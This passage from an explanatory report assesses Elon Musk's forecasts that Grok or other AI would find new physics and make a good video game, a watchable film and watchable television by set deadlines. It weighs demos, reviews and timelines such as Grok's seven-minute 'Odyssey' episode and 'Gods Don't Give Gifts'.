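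Musk said only that Grok "might" discover new physics in 2026, so that forecast is *unscorable* too. The forecast for July 2027 is *open* for Grok on both readings, and Grok has produced no physics result so far. AI in general has probably *met* the forecast on the lenient reading, provided physicists accept GPT-5.2's proof, but the forecast remains *open* on the strict reading. Grok could plausibly produce a theoretical result within seven months, given what a competitor's model has done and how well Grok has worked with mathematicians. Experimental confirmation of a new law in that time is much less likely, because Grok would first have to propose the law and physicists would then have to design and run the experiment.

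## Did AI make a good video game and a watchable film by the end of 2026?

AI has made a watchable film on the lenient reading, but no really good AI video game has turned up. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film made entirely of AI-generated images, opened in a Los Angeles cinema on 4 December 2026 to mixed reviews. Musk's company has released seven minutes of the full-length film he promised for this year. The film and video game forecasts both run until 31 December. The television forecast expired at the end of 2025 and came true only on the lenient reading.

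### From a four-hour shooter to a good game

The game in the launch demo was a first-person shooter. Business Today reported that a developer named Danny made it in four hours with a preview version of Grok 4. Grok helped with the code and with finding textures and other art, one of the harder jobs for someone making a game alone.

Musk acknowledged that Grok could not yet use a game engine, watch video well enough to test a game by playing it, or judge whether the game was fun. An engine supplies ready-made physics, lighting and controls, so a model that can operate one doesn't have to write them from scratch. Video understanding helps a model catch faults that produce no error message, such as characters sinking through the floor.

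Fun is the hardest of the three to train. xAI's reinforcement learning depends on answers that a computer can check, and a computer can check whether a game crashes but not whether people will still enjoy it after ten hours. Musk's idea was for a later model to judge this itself, but its judgements would have to match those of human players.

The "great" game that Musk promised in October 2025 is to come from a studio he had announced about a year earlier, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk's AI-fuelled fever dream gets even hotter*. When he announced the studio, he complained that giant corporations owned too many game companies. He made the promise while sharing a Grok clip of a man on a unicycle charging a burning tank. The clip looked like a game but was not playable. PC Gamer thought the studio might well release something in 2026 but doubted it would be great.

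The user who first posted the clip had written that Grok would one day generate games "dynamically", according to Video Games Chronicle. Danny instead used AI to produce the code and art for a game that runs like any other. In a dynamic game, the AI would produce the pictures during play, separately for each player, which takes far more computing power.

Musk seems to have this second method in mind for 2027. TweakTown's *Elon Musk says xAI will generate high-quality video games 'at scale'* quotes a later post in which he predicted "real-time, high-quality shows and video games at scale" for that year, customised to each person. That prediction is compatible with his 2026 forecast, since one good game could come before thousands of personalised ones.

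Grok's demos became more ambitious. In August 2026 Grok 4.6 built a shooter in 48 hours, and in September Grok 4.7 made a game in the style of *Grand Theft Auto* from a single prompt. Needing only one prompt is a big advance on needing four hours of a developer's time. But the prompt left less for the model to invent than it may seem, because the name of a famous series already specifies a city, cars to steal and people to shoot. A demo also has to impress people for only a few minutes, while players of a released game will find its dull stretches and bugs.

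On the lenient reading, the demos probably fulfil Musk's easier forecast that Grok would produce a game that runs. But Danny's shooter already ran, so the only new part of that forecast was that the model would operate a game engine itself. On the strict reading, the forecast stays *open* unless Grok operated the engine.

TweakTown mentions *Arc Raiders*, a popular 2025 shooter with some AI-generated content. It is the closest to a success among released games, but a conventional studio built it, and counting it as an AI game would mean counting any game with a few AI-made voices or textures. TweakTown also wrote that it had yet to see even a small section of an AI-generated game that looked impressive, though this seems to predate the August and September demos.

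No largely AI-made game of 2026 with strong reviews or sales has turned up, and neither has a release from xAI's studio. So many small games come out that a good one could have gone unnoticed, but a mostly AI-made game that critics rated highly would have been big news. The forecast of a really good AI game is therefore *open* on both readings, and so is the promise about the studio. Both look likely to fail, because only 25 days remain for developers to release a game and for critics to play it and like it.

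### Grok's *Odyssey*

When Musk promised in October 2025 that Grok would make a watchable film, he also promised "really good movies in 2027", PC Gamer reported. In July 2026 he said the first film would be a full-length *Odyssey*, made before the end of the year by Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator. Variety India quoted him as saying it would be "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer". He had spent weeks attacking Christopher Nolan's film of the same poem, mainly over its casting of Black and transgender actors.

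On 23 October the company released a seven-minute video that it called the first episode of a series. *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan’s film* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the announcement did not give the number of episodes. No second episode has appeared since.

People did much of the work. The company credited Dev Walker, a director who specialises in AI films, and Wonder Studios, an AI production company that has raised more than $15 million. They edited the episode from Grok Imagine footage, according to Clubic's *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée* (2026).

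Editing takes a lot of work because video models generate short clips. Grok Imagine made six-second clips when it came out in July 2025, according to Video Games Chronicle, and a 90-minute film would need at least 900 of them. It would still need 360 clips at 15 seconds each, a length Clubic mentions. A face, a costume or the light can change from one clip to the next, and someone has to notice and fix it. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a viewer who complained that the hard cuts made it obvious where one prompt ended and another began.

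Most reviewers disliked the result. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's answer to Christopher Nolan's Odyssey* called it "a spectacular failure", but this was an opinion piece that also attacked Musk's "ugly" reasons for making it, and the writer's anger may have affected the judgment of the visuals. Vargas (2026), in *Grok’s AI-generated Odyssey series is seven minutes of nothing happening beautifully*, is more useful because he separates what worked from what didn't. He found the ancient landscapes convincing but the faces interchangeable and the performances robotic.

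TechCrunch's reviewer found the first seven minutes of Grok's AI-generated *Odyssey* less ugly than he had expected. In the review, which Ammon News reprinted as *Grok releases the first seven minutes of its AI-generated 'Odyssey'* (2026), he says that at moments he might have believed he was watching real actors on a real sea, but that the episode lacked "any sense of artistry, inspiration, or human interest". According to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *AI版《奥德赛》首七分钟发布，外媒评价：不如诺兰版有艺术性* (2026), he was checking how much time was left before the halfway point and could hardly imagine wanting another seven minutes. His reaction is direct evidence against calling the episode watchable. It also suggests that better image quality alone would not have changed his mind, since he had few complaints about the images.

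Some viewers on X were kinder and saw it as a good step forward for AI video. Others asked why a historically accurate *Odyssey* was in English.

Musk's promise of a full-length film is still open. At seven minutes an episode, a 90-minute *Odyssey* would take thirteen episodes. The first took the company three months, and it would have to release the other twelve by 31 December, or about one every two days. The company may have more footage ready than it has shown. Even then, the new episodes would have to be much better than the first for the film to be watchable.

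### AI films from other makers

Musk's launch forecast does not require the film to be made with Grok, and other film-makers have finished whole features with AI. Fountain 0, an AI film company, released two in 2026. *Dreams of Violets* premiered at New York's Tribeca Festival in June and was the first entirely AI-generated film in the programme of a major festival, according to *‘Dreams of Violets’ Review*. Experienced programmers thought the film worth showing, though they may have chosen it partly because it was a novelty.

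The company's second film, *Odysseus: The Fall*, followed in September and runs for two and a half hours. Co-founder Ash Koosha made it almost alone. He wrote and directed it, composed the music and used his own face for the title character. gen-ai.news' *The 2.5-hour AI-generated Odyssey movie is 2.5 hours too long* (2026) reports that The Verge's reviewer thought it was two and a half hours too long. The film shows that one person working almost alone can now make a film of that length with AI tools, but it is poor evidence for Musk's forecast, which was about whether people would want to watch the result.

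*Gods Don't Give Gifts* is better evidence for Musk's claim. Its director, Zack London, built a large following with AI-generated shorts on his channel Gossip Goblin, and Musk is a fan. The film is an anthology set on a dying future Earth. In one story, a man and a mollusc fight to the death in a virtual world. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) confirms that AI created every image.

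Nearly everything else came from people. Human actors perform all the voices, the music is human too, and the musician Grimes appears briefly in person, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). London said that about 31 people worked on the film and that the team put in 60-hour weeks for a year. If all of them worked the whole year, that comes to roughly 97,000 hours:

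31 people × 60 hours × 52 weeks = 96,720 hours

The true figure is probably lower, since few films employ everyone from start to finish, but making the film still took far more work than typing a prompt. London compares AI to a new form of computer-generated imagery that makes it possible to film scenes he couldn't otherwise afford. His producer, Edward Saatchi, has been telling wary cinema owners that the film is "human-made".

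In November, however, the Academy ruled the film ineligible for the animated feature Oscar because its rules define animation as a human craft. That ruling concerns how the film-makers produced the images and has no bearing on the film's quality.

*First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (Camp, 2026) reports mixed reviews. The Los Angeles run ends on 10 December and the wide release is due on 22 January 2027, so there will be little evidence from ordinary audiences before Musk's deadline. Those audiences may be hard to win over, since TheWrap's *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* (2026) notes that younger people in particular dislike the idea of AI-generated films. However, refusing to buy a ticket on principle would not show that the film is unwatchable.

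The count also includes two other AI features, *Sanxingdui: Future Past* and *Critterz*. *Sanxingdui* reached Chinese cinemas in October, so *Gods Don't Give Gifts* can be the first AI feature only in US cinemas, which is how TheWrap limits the claim. *Critterz*, an animated film backed by OpenAI, was supposed to premiere at Cannes in May but missed the festival.

AI feature films also existed before 2026, such as *Where the Robots Grow*, an 87-minute animation from 2024. If one of them was watchable, the "first watchable AI movie" came out earlier than Musk predicted. That should not count against him, so the verdict here depends only on whether a watchable AI film exists by his deadline.

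The forecast is *met* on the lenient reading, which allows human voices. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* has human voices and got mixed reviews in its first week, which is enough because "watchable" is a low standard. The forecast is *open* for now on the strict reading, which requires AI-made sound as well as pictures and so rules out that film. *Dreams of Violets* might pass if its sound is also AI-made, but a place at a festival does not show that reviewers found it worth watching. Reviews of *Sanxingdui: Future Past* could also settle the matter.

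### Half an hour of watchable television

Musk expected the first half hour of watchable AI television in 2025, a year before he expected a watchable film. The best-known candidate is an AI-made Indian series based on the *Mahabharata*, the ancient Sanskrit epic. It began in October 2025 on JioHotstar, one of India's largest streaming services, and its episodes total much more than half an hour.

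The series meets the lenient reading, which requires 30 minutes of mostly AI-made video with a willing audience. A major broadcaster commissioned it and probably would not have kept showing it without viewers. The strict reading also requires praise, and many viewers mocked the visuals. The famous religious story may also have drawn people who would not have watched the same visuals with an unknown plot.

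The television forecast is therefore *met* on the lenient reading but *missed* on the strict one. The *missed* verdict is less certain, because a single well-liked AI programme from the last months of 2025 would overturn it. Grok's *Odyssey* doesn't change that verdict, because its only episode came out ten months after the deadline and is 23 minutes too short.
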